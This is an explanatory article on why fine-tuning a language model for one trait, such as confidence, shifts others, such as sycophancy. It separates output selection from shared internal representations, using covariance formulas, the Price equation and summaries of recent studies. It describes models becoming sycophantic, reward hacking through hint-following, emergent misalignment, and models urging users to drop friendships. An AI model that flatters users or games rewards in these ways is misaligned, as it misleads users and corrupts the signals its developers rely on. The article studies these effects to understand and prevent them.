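# Selection and shared representations as causes of spillover in fine-tuned language models

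## Fine-tuning, kept outputs and the two routes to spillover

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model after its initial, general training on large amounts of text. Developers use it to change how a model behaves, but it often changes more than they intended. For example, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reported that models trained to sound warmer also became more sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to flatter and affirm users and to mirror their beliefs, sometimes even when those beliefs are false.

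A simpler, hypothetical case raises the question of what causes spillover. A developer wants a model to sound less hesitant. She has it write several answers to each of a few hundred questions, keeps the most confident answers, and trains the model on them. The model becomes more confident, but it also flatters its users more, which she didn't intend.

When a model fine-tuned on confident answers becomes more flattering, the answers the developer kept may have been more flattering than the ones discarded. For example, an answer that opens by telling the user he is absolutely right is both confident and flattering, and a developer who keeps many such answers is training on flattery without knowing it. Alternatively, the kept answers may have been no more flattering than the discarded ones, and learning to sound confident may have changed something inside the model that flattery also depends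 on. Testing the finished model would give the same result in both cases, but choosing answers more carefully would fix only the first problem.

### Dispositions and the judges that score them

A disposition, or trait, is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts. One flattering reply is weak evidence of a trait, because models generate text partly at random and some prompts elicit flattery. Researchers therefore measure a trait as a rate or an average over many replies.

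Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the rate in *Behavioral Couplings* by asking a model ten questions ten times each and having a second language model, the judge, decide whether each of the 100 replies showed the behaviour. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used a graded score instead in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, which covered 24 traits with at least 100 test questions each. Their judge first rated whether a reply gave any evidence about the trait, and the researchers discarded replies rated below 50 out of 100. The judge then scored the rest from 0 to 100 against a written description of the trait.

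Certainty and sycophancy are both on that list of 24, so the developer's experiment would need no new instruments. Its outcome would be hard to predict. When Hunter and colleagues trained models for certainty, agreeableness fell by about 2.2 standard deviations on their scale, whereas the effect forecast from human psychology was near zero.

To check the scores, Hunter and colleagues had a second judge re-score 1,200 replies. The two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.92, though for single traits it ranged from 0.69 to 0.95. This agreement is better evidence against noise than against errors that both judges share, and the judge was compared with human raters only in spot-checks.

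The target trait, A, is the trait a fine-tune is meant to change. An off-target trait, B, is any other measured trait. Spillover is the change in B after a fine-tune aimed at A, whatever its cause. In the invented case, A is confidence and B is flattery.

### How training turns chosen outputs into behaviour

The simplest kind of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model receives a prompt and a response, and training raises the probability of each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in that response, regardless of why the developer chose it. If the developer picked an answer for its firm tone and the answer also contains a compliment, training makes both the tone and the compliment more likely.

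Rejection sampling adds a selection step before SFT. In the version Lambert (2026) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model writes a number of answers to each prompt, often 10 to 30 or more. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the original model on the top scorers. All the candidate answers form the pool, and those selected form the kept set. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Taking the best answer per prompt keeps one answer to every prompt, while taking the best five answers overall keeps two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. The second rule therefore selects among prompts as well as answers. If the prompts that draw confident answers are those in which users air their opinions, the kept set can become more flattering just because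 it contains a larger share of those prompts.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement-learning method that selects answers by weighting them. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer gets a score. To get an answer's weight, the method subtracts the group's average from its score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four answers have confidence scores of 80, 60, 40 and 20, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is about 22.4, so the weights are roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then makes the first two answers more probable and the last two less. If the first two also happened to flatter the user, training reinforces flattery even though the reward doesn't measure it.

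In GRPO, the kept set is the answers that the reward weights up. The developer with her few hundred questions applied rejection sampling to a single pool. GRPO instead draws a new pool from the current model at every step, so a model that has begun to flatter more also produces more flattering candidates. In the runs by Hunter and colleagues, each step used ten prompts with eight answers each, training lasted at most fifteen steps, and the reward was the judge's score for the target trait.

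Many of these experiments do not update all of a model's weights. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) sets out, freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · UV

U and V are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α sets the size of the addition. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, the adapter has about 262,000 numbers to learn instead of 16.8 million. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a review, cites evidence that in instruction tuning LoRA shifts a model's output probabilities less than full fine-tuning does and keeps the model closer to what it knew before. The amount of spillover measured with adapters may therefore differ from the amount under full fine-tuning.

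### Activations and directions

Activations are the numbers that a model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a text. They vary with the text, while the model's weights stay fixed between training updates. The activations at any one layer form a long list, which one can treat as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions.

Some traits correspond, at least roughly, to directions in that space. A common way to find an activation direction for flattery is to subtract the average activations over plain replies from the average over flattering replies. A researcher can then measure how far the activations on a new reply lie along that direction. She can also add the direction to the activations while the model is writing, or remove it, and see whether flattery rises or falls. This second test is more informative, because a direction may track a trait without affecting it.

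Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, therefore distinguish between traits that can be scored from the text alone and traits that are scored on the model's activations. Whether a reply is flattering doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it. But an activation score can become less accurate after an update, because the model may represent flattery along a somewhat different direction, and the old measurement will then miss part of it.

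### The two routes

The developer wants to know what would have happened to flattery if the kept answers had contained as much of it as the pool.

To find out, she can build a matched kept set, chosen for A but balanced so that B is as common in it as in the pool. Suppose 30% of the answers in the pool are flattering, compared with 45% of those she kept. Training on the kept answers raises the model's rate of flattery on test prompts from 30% to 42%. She then trains the original model on a second set that is just as confident, but in which only 30% of the answers are flattering. This raises the rate to 35%, so the spillover falls from 12 points to 5.

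The 7 points are selection-mediated spillover, the part that would vanish if the kept set had the same B content as the pool. The 5 points are provisionally representation-mediated spillover, the part that remains when B content is held at the pool's level, because learning A alters internal features or parameters that B also uses. This second label is provisional because several other things could also have changed flattery in the meantime.

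Because the first part is defined by subtraction, the two parts always add up to the total, even if they interact. For example, learning confidence might make a model quicker to pick up any flattery in its training answers. This effect would require both the shared feature and the extra flattery, but the subtraction counts all of it as selection.

Written out as causal paths, the two routes differ near the start:

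- Choosing for A raises the share of B in the kept set; training on that set makes text with B in it more probable; the parameters change accordingly, and the model shows more B.
- Choosing for A gives a kept set rich in A and ordinary in B; to reproduce A, training changes features that B also draws on; the model shows more B, although the training text gave it no extra B to copy.

Both routes change the model's parameters, since a fine-tuned model has nowhere else to keep what it has learned. Selection and weight changes are therefore not competing explanations, and much of the evidence that seems to favour the second route, shared representations, is neutral. For example, a researcher might find that the flattery direction is more active after fine-tuning for confidence, but training on flattering answers would produce that too. To tell the routes apart, she needs to know what was in the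 training text, or to vary it.

Each route can be seen nearly on its own. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, begin with an idealised model that has no parameters and therefore no shared features. It has only a separate list of answer probabilities for each prompt, which optimisation reweights towards higher reward. Sycophancy still rises whenever sycophantic answers are over-represented among the high-reward ones. They express this condition exactly as a covariance.

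Hahm and colleagues come close to the opposite case. They first trained models on documents about a fictitious character that explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages human friendships. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the rubber-duck style, and the models began urging users to let their friendships go. Across three such characters and two models, the untargeted behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of replies from models trained on the documents, and in none from models that hadn't seen them. Both groups were fine-tuned on the same answers, so the difference must come from what the models had learned beforehand. Emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts, is the best-known suspected case of this route outside such constructed examples.

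Ordinary training mixes the two routes, and GRPO mixes them repeatedly. If a step aimed at confidence raises flattery a little through a shared feature, the next pool of outputs contains more flattery for selection to act on. After a dozen steps, a matched comparison at the end of the run can no longer show how much each route contributed, so the matching has to be done at each step.

### Other changes that can pass for either route

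Drift is change in traits that occurs under almost any fine-tune, whatever the target trait. Hunter and colleagues found some even after training on data meant to elicit nothing in particular. Matching B content doesn't remove drift, so drift is included in the 5 points left after the developer's subtraction, where it looks like the effect of a shared representation. The developer can measure drift with a third fine-tune, on answers drawn from the pool at random. If that fine-tune alone raises flattery from 30% to 33%, only 2 of the 5 points can be attributed to confidence. Lambert recommends such random kept sets for a more routine purpose, to check that a reward model is helping at all.

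A trained model can also pick up habits from a guide model, which is a different model that wrote its training responses. In the invented case the model wrote its own answers, so the pool was about as flattering as the model. Had a more flattering model written them, the pool would have been more flattering than the model was before training, and a matched kept set would have passed on the excess. Hunter and colleagues saw trained models shift towards some of their guides. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a sycophantic teacher's influence through preference data on neutral subjects, where a developer is unlikely to look for it. A random kept set from the same pool carries both the guide's habits and the drift, so using it as the comparison removes both effects without separating them.

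Lastly, the judge's scores for A and B may overlap. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language models used as judges often conflate distinct qualities, such as fluency and relevance, so that a score for one partly reflects the other. A judge that mistakes a firm tone for flattery will report more flattery after any fine-tuning for confidence, even if users receive no more compliments than before. If the same judge also picks the training answers and mistakes compliments for confidence, it will keep answers that contain compliments, and the resulting spillover will be real and caused by selection.

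The size of this problem is uncertain. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered audit of essay scoring, looked for the halo effect, in which a good impression on one quality raises the marks for others. In its main comparison, the LLM judges showed more halo than low-halo human raters and about as much as high-halo ones. On two further essay sets, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. The estimates also depended heavily on the calibration. Halo estimates for the same humans ranged from .00 to .26 under one calibration and from .36 to .59 under another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows earlier advice to have the judge score one criterion at a time, which is sensible but cannot help where the written descriptions of the two traits overlap.

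### Names in the literature

The two routes have no settled names. "Selection-mediated" and "representation-mediated" are descriptions, so a search for them will find little. The terms papers use don't distinguish between the two routes.

Hunter and colleagues use "spillover" for any change in B when A is elicited, including changes caused by a system prompt without any training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* uses "transfer" for the passing of one trait from a teacher to the model trained on its data, with no second trait involved. Hahm and colleagues use "behavioral coupling" for the relation between two behaviours when fine-tuning on one brings out the other.

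"Hitchhiking" is the easiest term to misread, because it covers more than the first route. Soubki and colleagues apply it to a trait that the reward does not target but that rises or falls as training redistributes probability among answers. They call the corresponding term in their equation "selection". This term weights each answer by how much its probability changed between two versions of the model, on held-out prompts, whatever caused the change. For a trait that can be scored from the text alone, the equation assigns the whole change to selection by construction. Flattery would count as hitchhiking whether it spread through a feature shared with confidence or was over-represented among the rewarded answers.

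"Drift" also has two meanings. Hunter and colleagues use it for change that does not depend on the target, while Shapira and colleagues use "behavioral drift" for the rise in sycophancy that the reward itself produces.

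## How selecting outputs for one trait shifts another

Filtering outputs by confidence alone can still change how much flattery a training set contains. The size of the change depends on how often the two traits occur together in the pool, and a few counts are enough to calculate it.

### The covariance of a filter

A developer might have a pool of 1,000 answers, of which 400 are confident, 300 are flattering and 192 are both. The developer keeps only the confident answers. Flattering answers made up 30% of the pool, but they make up 48% of the kept set (192 of 400). If the two traits were unrelated, about 120 of the kept answers would be flattering, 72 fewer than there are.

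For a general formula, let keep be 1 for an answer that the developer keeps and 0 for one that she discards. Let B be 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for any other, and let E[·] stand for the average over the pool. E[keep] is then the fraction of answers she keeps (0.4), and E[keep · B] is the fraction that are both kept and flattering (0.192). Dividing 0.192 by 0.4 gives B's share in the kept set. Subtracting B's share in the pool gives the shift:

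E[keep · B] / E[keep] − E[B] = (E[keep · B] − E[keep] · E[B]) / E[keep] = Cov(keep, B) / E[keep]

The covariance here is 0.192 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.072. Dividing it by 0.4 gives 0.18, the 18 points between 30% and 48%.

In this pool, only 108 of the 600 discarded answers (18%) contain flattery, a smaller share than among the kept answers. If flattery were equally common in both groups, the covariance would be zero and the filter would not change the rate of flattery. If confident answers contained flattery less often than hesitant ones, the covariance would be negative and the same filter would reduce flattery.

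The shift also depends on how mixed the pool is. The developer keeps 64% of the flattering answers and about 30% of the others. The covariance equals the gap between these rates multiplied by 0.3 × 0.7, the shares of flattering and unflattering answers in the pool. When almost all or almost none of the answers are flattering, this product is close to zero, and a moderately strict filter barely changes the share of flattering answers. Shapira and colleagues find the same factor in their analysis of reward optimisation. A model that assigns high probability to the correct answer, whatever the user believes, seldom writes sycophantic answers that a biased reward could reinforce.

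### Stricter selection and repeated rounds

Suppose the developer draws N answers at a time and keeps a confident one whenever there is one. With the same pool, flattering answers make up 37% of the kept set for N = 2, 44% for N = 4 and just over 47% for N = 8. The share can't pass 48%, which is the share among the pool's confident answers, because a yes-or-no filter treats all confident answers alike.

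A graded score has no such ceiling, and what matters then is the make-up of the very top of the pool. For best-of-N selection, Shapira and colleagues derive an exact formula:

change in B = N · Cov(B, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the pool that scores no higher than a given answer. With N = 16, selection multiplies the probability of an answer at the 99th percentile by about 13.8 and that of an answer at the 90th by about 3.3. It reduces the probability of an answer at the median to almost zero.

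Stricter selection can therefore reverse the direction of the shift. For example, 48% of the 400 most confident answers may be flattering, while the ten most confident are mostly blunt corrections and include only one flattering answer. Keeping only those ten would reduce flattery to 10%, well below its rate in the pool. Shapira and colleagues describe a reversal in the other direction. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises or falls depending on whether sycophantic answers earn more reward on average than corrective ones. Under strong optimisation, a few sycophantic answers with extremely high rewards can increase sycophancy even when corrective answers earn more on average. A shift measured under mild selection does not reliably predict the shift under strict selection unless one also knows how the other trait varies with the score.

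Africa and Mani (2026) prove in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that no reversal can occur if the share of answers showing B moves in only one direction as the score rises. Drawing more candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one never makes B less common if that share never falls, and never makes B more common if it never rises.

Repeated rounds of selection are equivalent to one stricter round, at least if the model reproduces the kept answers exactly each time. Taking the best of four answers from a model that already writes best-of-4 answers is equivalent to taking the best of 16 from the original model, and a third round is equivalent to taking the best of 64. Repeated rounds therefore have the same ceiling as a single strict round for a yes-or-no trait, and can produce the same reversals for a graded one.

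Real models also generalise from their kept sets, so the second pool may contain answers that were almost absent from the first. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this for wrong answers that an automatic checker accepts. In their idealised model, the growth in these answers' share of all accepted answers has two terms. One is proportional to their current share. The other, "leakage", is positive when the parameter change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours wrong accepted answers over correct ones. Leakage comes from overlapping gradients, which belong to the representation route, so both routes can contribute to the growth.

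### Which prompts survive

A filter on answers usually filters prompts as well. Suppose half of the 1,000 answers respond to questions in which users air opinions and half to factual questions:

| Kind of question | Answers | Confident | Flattering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 500 | 300 | 240 | 168 |
| Factual | 500 | 100 | 60 | 24 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 192 |

The totals are the same as before. If confidence and flattery were unrelated within each kind of question, 144 of the opinion answers and 12 of the factual ones would show both. The kept set would then be 39% flattering, even though the developer would not have favoured flattering answers over plain ones within either kind. Therefore, 9 of the 18 percentage points arise because opinion questions supply three quarters of the kept set instead of half. The other 9 arise because confident answers are more often flattering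 within each kind.

The covariance in the filter formula is the average covariance within prompts plus the covariance across prompts between how many answers survive and how many are flattering. Keeping an equal number of answers to each prompt removes the second part. If the developer kept 100 confident answers for each kind of prompt, 40% would be flattering, and the shift would fall from 18 points to 10.

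The two parts also act on a model differently. If a model stored a separate list of answer probabilities for every prompt, extra opinion questions in its training set would not change what it learned to say to any one prompt, so only the part within prompts would matter. A language model can carry flattery over from opinion questions to factual ones, so the mix of prompts matters too. Selection in a language model therefore depends on generalisation, as the representation route does, but the model learns to flatter elsewhere from flattering training text rather than from confident training text.

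### The Price equation

The filter formula applies when each answer is either kept or discarded. It doesn't fit GRPO directly, because GRPO's weights can be negative and average zero within each group. Soubki and colleagues replace the keep variable with the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. This gives the equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait.

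Let P_t(x, a) be the probability that prompt x comes up and the model at step t gives answer a, and let s_t(x, a) be the trait score of that pair. The trait level T_t is the average of s_t under P_t. Let ω = P_{t+1} / P_t, so a pair whose probability doubles has ω = 2. Because the new probabilities sum to 1, the average of ω under P_t is 1.

An average over the new model's answers equals an average over the old model's answers weighted by ω. This holds as long as the new model gives no answer that was impossible for the old one. The change in the trait level is then:

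ΔT = E_t[ω · s_{t+1}] − E_t[s_t]

= E_t[ω · s_t] − E_t[s_t] + E_t[ω · (s_{t+1} − s_t)]

= Cov_t(ω, s_t) + E_t[ω · Δs]

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when answers with high trait scores gain probability. The remainder is the transmission term, which covers changes in the score of the same answer. In biology, offspring can differ from their parents even when all parents reproduce equally well. Similarly, an update to a language model can change its activations on a fixed text, and therefore any score computed from them.

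The developer's filter is a special case. If training reproduced her kept set exactly, ω would be 2.5 for each of the 400 confident answers and 0 for the rest. The covariance would be 2.5 × 0.192 − 0.3 = 0.18, as before.

### A table of answers

Soubki and colleagues first tried the equation on a policy stored as a table. It covers 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, and has a separate adjustable number for each of the 8,192 pairs. Each pair has a hidden quality, which alone determines how likely the answer is to earn a reward, and either has or lacks a trait. The researchers made the trait more common among high-quality answers in some runs and among low-quality answers in others. They then ran 2,000 GRPO updates.

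The trait rose when it was positively correlated with quality and fell when the correlation was negative, while the reward followed the same curve in every setting. An update on one prompt does not change the others, so shared features could not have caused the trait to shift. The table therefore shows that selection alone can shift a trait that earns no reward, but it gives little indication of how much of the spillover in a language model comes from selection.

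The equation matched these curves exactly, as it must when every probability is known. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so researchers must estimate the covariance from a sample. In the table, where the exact result was known, samples of 64 or more answers per step kept the final error to about half a percentage point. Smaller samples gave errors of up to 2.4 points.

### Hints of varying accuracy

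In the second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. Each prompt included a hint, such as a user's guess, and the reward depended only on whether the model chose the right option. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and another condition had no hints. Each run had 100 updates, each using 16 new questions with eight answers per question, and they repeated every condition three times.

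The sycophancy test used 512 fixed questions, each given to the model with two different wrong hints. The score is how much more often the model chose a given wrong option when the hint suggested that option than when it suggested another wrong one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and a model that always copies them scores 1. This is better than counting how often the model agrees with a hint, since a weak model will sometimes agree by accident.

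Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect at the end of training. The Price estimate was within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

Soubki and colleagues treat hint-following as a trait that the reward did not target, but following hints was also a way to earn the reward. A model that can't do the sums and guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. Copying hints raises its accuracy to 50% if half the hints are right and to 90% if 90% of them are, but does not improve it if only 25% are right.

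The filter formula also gives a threshold of 25% hint accuracy. A guessing model agrees with the hint in 25% of its answers, and among its correct answers, the share that agree with the hint equals the hint's accuracy. Rewarding correctness therefore selects for agreement by 25 points when hints are 50% accurate and by 65 points when they are 90% accurate. At 25% accuracy it doesn't select for or against agreement, and at 10% it selects against agreement by 15 points. The model didn't end up avoiding the 10%-accurate hints much, perhaps because avoiding them would have raised a guesser's accuracy only from 25% to 30%.

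If B is a means of earning reward rather than a by-product, removing it can lower the model's reward. In the table, a developer could have balanced the trait out of the rewarded answers without losing reward. In the arithmetic task, balancing out agreement with the hints would take away the model's shortcut, and its reward would fall until it learned to do the sums. Hint-following is closer to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a loophole in the task, than to a trait that only accompanies success.

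The experiment is still good evidence for selection, more because of its design than because of the fit. For a given random seed, every condition used the same underlying questions in the same order. The researchers changed how often agreement coincided with correctness, which amounts to changing the covariance between B and the reward, and the trait changed in response.

### Fifteen internal features

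The third experiment tracked traits inside a model. Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They applied it to layer 12 of the 24-layer Qwen3.5-2B-Base and trained the model with GRPO on school-level word problems.

Before training began, they chose 15 of 32,768 features. Five had the strongest positive correlations with correct answers (about 0.25 to 0.27), five had the strongest negative ones (about −0.37 to −0.40), and five controls had almost no correlation. An answer's score for a feature was the feature's highest activation anywhere in that answer.

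The researchers put trainable LoRA adapters only in the layers above layer 12 and froze layer 12 and the layers below it. A given text therefore produced the same layer-12 activations at every training step, so the transmission term was zero. Features could rise or fall only because the model wrote different answers.

Features that had accompanied correct answers generally rose, and those that had accompanied wrong answers generally fell. Most of the change came within the first three to five of the 20 updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The controls stayed near their starting levels overall. For the ten non-control features, the predicted and measured changes per update had a correlation of 0.98, with a slope of 1.02. The direction of the changes is more informative than this fit, because the researchers had measured the correlations with reward before training.

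A further set of runs added adapters to all 24 layers, so that the activations on a fixed text could change too. Transmission was on average 55.2% as large as the measured change for the five features with positive correlations, and 2.1% as large for the five with negative correlations. Over the first three updates, selection raised one feature by about 0.10 but transmission lowered it by about 0.15, so the feature fell by about 0.05 and the total change alone would not have revealed the effect of selection.

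These early estimates needed a separate check because the weights over the first three updates were so uneven that 512 sampled answers carried about as much information as 6 to 12 evenly weighted ones. The researchers generated fresh answers from both versions of the model and scored them directly. For this feature, the opposing signs appeared again in all three runs.

### Why a close fit does not identify the route

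The weights ω include every change in probability, whatever caused it, so a change that came through a shared feature also counts as selection.

In the earlier example with the matched kept set, the developer trained on answers that were no more flattering than the pool, and flattery still rose from 30% to 35%. Flattering answers therefore have an average ω of 35/30, or about 1.17, and the covariance is (35/30) × 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.05. All 5 percentage points count as selection, even though the developer hadn't selected any extra flattery.

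The transmission term can't distinguish selection from shared representations, because it is zero by definition for any trait measured from the output. Even for traits inside the model, the term captures only how the measurement on a fixed text changes, and a shared feature may make the model flatter more without changing that measurement. Freezing the lower layers doesn't rule out shared representations either, because the upper layers can still learn something that affects both traits and changes what the model writes.

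Biologists have had a similar argument about their own uses of the equation. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* uses a song-writing example to point out that the equation cannot predict the next generation, because both sides contain the same information, but it rejects the conclusion that the equation is useless. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, likewise values it more as a general theory of selection than as a predictor. The equation alone does not support a causal interpretation. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* describes it as a product rule for finite differences and cites work that adds formal counterfactual methods to provide one.

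Soubki and colleagues describe their method as accounting, not forecasting, so a correlation of 0.98 shows that they estimated the terms accurately. That accuracy is useful for monitoring a trait during training, but it doesn't help to choose between the two routes.

### Predictions that can fail

The filter formula is easier to prove wrong than the Price equation because it uses only the pool of answers and the rule for keeping them. A developer can compute its prediction before training and then check it against the trained model. The exact formulas of Shapira and colleagues can be tested in the same way, since they use the original model and the reward but not the trained model's probabilities.

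Africa and Mani ran a test of this kind on consistency training, a family of methods that train a model to give similar answers across samples, phrasings or formats. They first fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways: exploiting flaws in how a task was scored (reward hacking), emergent misalignment, confirming users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, or relying on a spurious cue in restaurant reviews. In most of the methods, each model then answered new prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those answers.

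The direction of the effect depended on the behaviour. Emergent misalignment fell in 115 of 160 runs and reward hacking in 111 of 175. Sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs and usually rose. Reliance on the spurious cue fell in 86 of 173, about what we would expect by chance.

The effect also depended on the model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Reward hacking fell in most runs on smaller models but rose in all ten runs on the two 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 23 points. Those ten runs used a single random seed, so they are weaker evidence than the rest.

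Ordinary rejection sampling gave a similar pattern. Africa and Mani had an independent reward model pick the best of several answers and trained four models on the selected answers. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average increase was 1.5 points. Emergent misalignment fell in 15 of 20. Reward hacking fell in 13 of 20, a result that chance could easily produce.

Selection among candidates explains little of this. When Africa and Mani sorted candidates by score, the rate of misbehaviour generally differed by less than 10 points between the best-scoring tenth and the others, so choosing among them can't shift the training set far under the filter formula. They also varied the number of candidates in their reward-hacking tests on Llama-3.1-8B. With a single candidate, which leaves nothing to select, three methods reduced hacking by 22, 17 and 15 points. Drawing up to 16 candidates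 never improved on those reductions by more than a few points, and sometimes increased hacking.

Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the text as a whole. The answers used for training can differ from the model's ordinary output even when the researchers discard nothing, for example because the model has revised a draft or always taken its most probable next word. This shift changes what the training text contains, so it isn't evidence for shared representations. To detect it, researchers have to compare the training text with ordinary samples from the model, because comparing kept candidates with discarded ones won't reveal it.

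The paper argues that selection contributed to the rise in sycophancy. When models were trained on a single most-probable answer to each prompt, as a baseline, sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average, whereas it rose under most of the consistency methods. But the differences between methods don't isolate selection as the cause. Among the methods that generate training answers, the largest increases came from two that do not choose between answers. These were self-refinement (+7.8 points), in which the model revises its own draft, and self-rewarding (+6.0), in which it adds a score to its only answer. Among the methods that do choose, taking the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, while using a separate ranking model to choose lowered it by 1.7.

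The strongest evidence in these results for selection as a cause of spillover comes from filtering prompts. Multi-view consistency adds the model's most probable answer to the training set only if its meaning matches an answer the model gives in another format, and drops the prompt otherwise. The baseline's answers come from the same kind of decoding, so the two training sets differ mainly in which prompts they include. Sycophancy rose by 7.2 points relative to the baseline (p = 0.042). This is suggestive, but no other candidate-scoring, filtering or refinement method differed significantly from the baseline on sycophancy, and the result would not be significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

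### The parallel with breeding

Breeders call the same problem a correlated response to selection. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness. Soubki and colleagues recount that within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

*Pleiotropy or linkage?* distinguishes two sources of correlations between traits. In pleiotropy, one gene affects both traits. In linkage disequilibrium, variants of separate genes occur together more often than expected by chance, for example because the genes are close together on a chromosome. Pleiotropy resembles a shared representation, and linkage disequilibrium resembles a pool of outputs in which confident answers happen to be flattering.

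Random mating can show whether traits are correlated because variants of separate genes occur together or because the same gene affects more than one trait, which is called pleiotropy. Each generation reshuffles the variants of separate genes, and for genes on different chromosomes the association halves every time. Reshuffling can't separate two effects of a single gene. *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria* describes an experiment in which Conner kept large populations of wild radish mating at random for nine generations. The correlations among six floral traits did not weaken, and he concluded that they were due to pleiotropy.

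The test is less decisive for genes that lie very close together, because reshuffling rarely separates them. *Multi-trait Improvement by Predicting Genetic Correlations in Breeding Crosses* simulated breeding programmes that also involved selection. The correlation between two traits shrank fastest under loose linkage, more slowly under tight linkage and most slowly under pleiotropy.

The simulation in *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity* completely reshuffles gene variants among all 1,000 individuals in a population, then measures the covariance again. The remaining covariance is due to pleiotropy, and the difference from the original value is due to linkage disequilibrium. The matched kept set allows the same subtraction for a fine-tune, but only for B content that a judge can score. A signal that no reader would recognise as flattery would remain in the set.

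The parallel fails in one respect. Pleiotropy is one cause of the correlation that breeders see in a population, and a shared feature may likewise be why a model's confident answers tend to flatter. The 72 excess flattering answers in the developer's pool could have come from such a feature or from habits the model learned separately. The filter formula gives 18 points in either case.

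## How shared representations carry a change to other behaviours

The filter formula gives the share of flattering answers in a training set, but not how the model responds to them. That response depends on how much the parameters that produce one behaviour also contribute to others. A short calculation shows how the training set and the model together determine the effect of a single small training step.

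### The effect of one training step

Every answer to a prompt has a gradient, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters. Each number is the rate at which the answer's log-probability would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Let g_i be the gradient of training answer i and w_i its weight. In SFT, all kept answers have the same positive weight and discarded answers have a weight of zero. In GRPO, the weights are the standardised scores, some of which are negative. A plain gradient step with learning rate η changes the parameters by

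Δθ = η · Σ w_i g_i

Now take an answer y′ to an unrelated prompt x′, neither of which occurs in the training set, and call its gradient g′. To estimate the change in its log-probability, multiply each parameter's change by the matching number in g′ and add up the results:

Δ log p(y′ | x′) ≈ g′ · Δθ = η · Σ w_i (g′ · g_i)

The product g′ · g_i is the overlap between the two answers. It is positive if the parameter changes that make training answer i more likely also make y′ more likely, and negative if they make y′ less likely. Selection determines how much weight each overlap gets in this sum, but the overlaps themselves depend on the model.

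*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), following earlier work by Ren and Sutherland, gives the same approximation for a single token and splits the overlap into factors. One factor is the gap between the model's prediction and the training token, so training on an answer the model would almost certainly have given anyway changes very little. Another factor, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a parameter change made for one prompt moves the model's raw outputs on another prompt. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes this kernel as similarity in the model's gradient space and warns that extending the framework to language models is not straightforward.

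Overlap is symmetric, as *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves for its version of the formula. If a step on a confident answer raises the log-probability of a flattering one, a step of the same size on the flattering answer raises the log-probability of the confident one by the same amount. The same paper cites a finding by Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one input on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. This stability matters because the formula describes only one step, and its error grows with the square of the learning rate. Most fine-tuning also uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, so the total change no longer separates exactly into one overlap per training answer.

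The pool of 1,000 answers from the filter example shows how weights and overlaps combine. Suppose the answers have the following average overlaps with a flattering reply to some unrelated question, in arbitrary units:

| Kind of answer | Overlap | Share of pool | Share of kept set | Share of matched kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, flattering | +0.82 | 19.2% | 48% | 30% |
| Confident, plain | −0.18 | 20.8% | 52% | 70% |
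| Hesitant, flattering | +0.62 | 10.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Hesitant, plain | −0.38 | 49.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted average | | 0 | +0.30 | +0.12 |

The model generated the pool of answers itself, so a plain gradient step on a random sample of the pool has no first-order effect on average. Raising the probability of every answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Any drift must come from chance features of the sample, from later steps, or from a pool that differs from the model's ordinary output.

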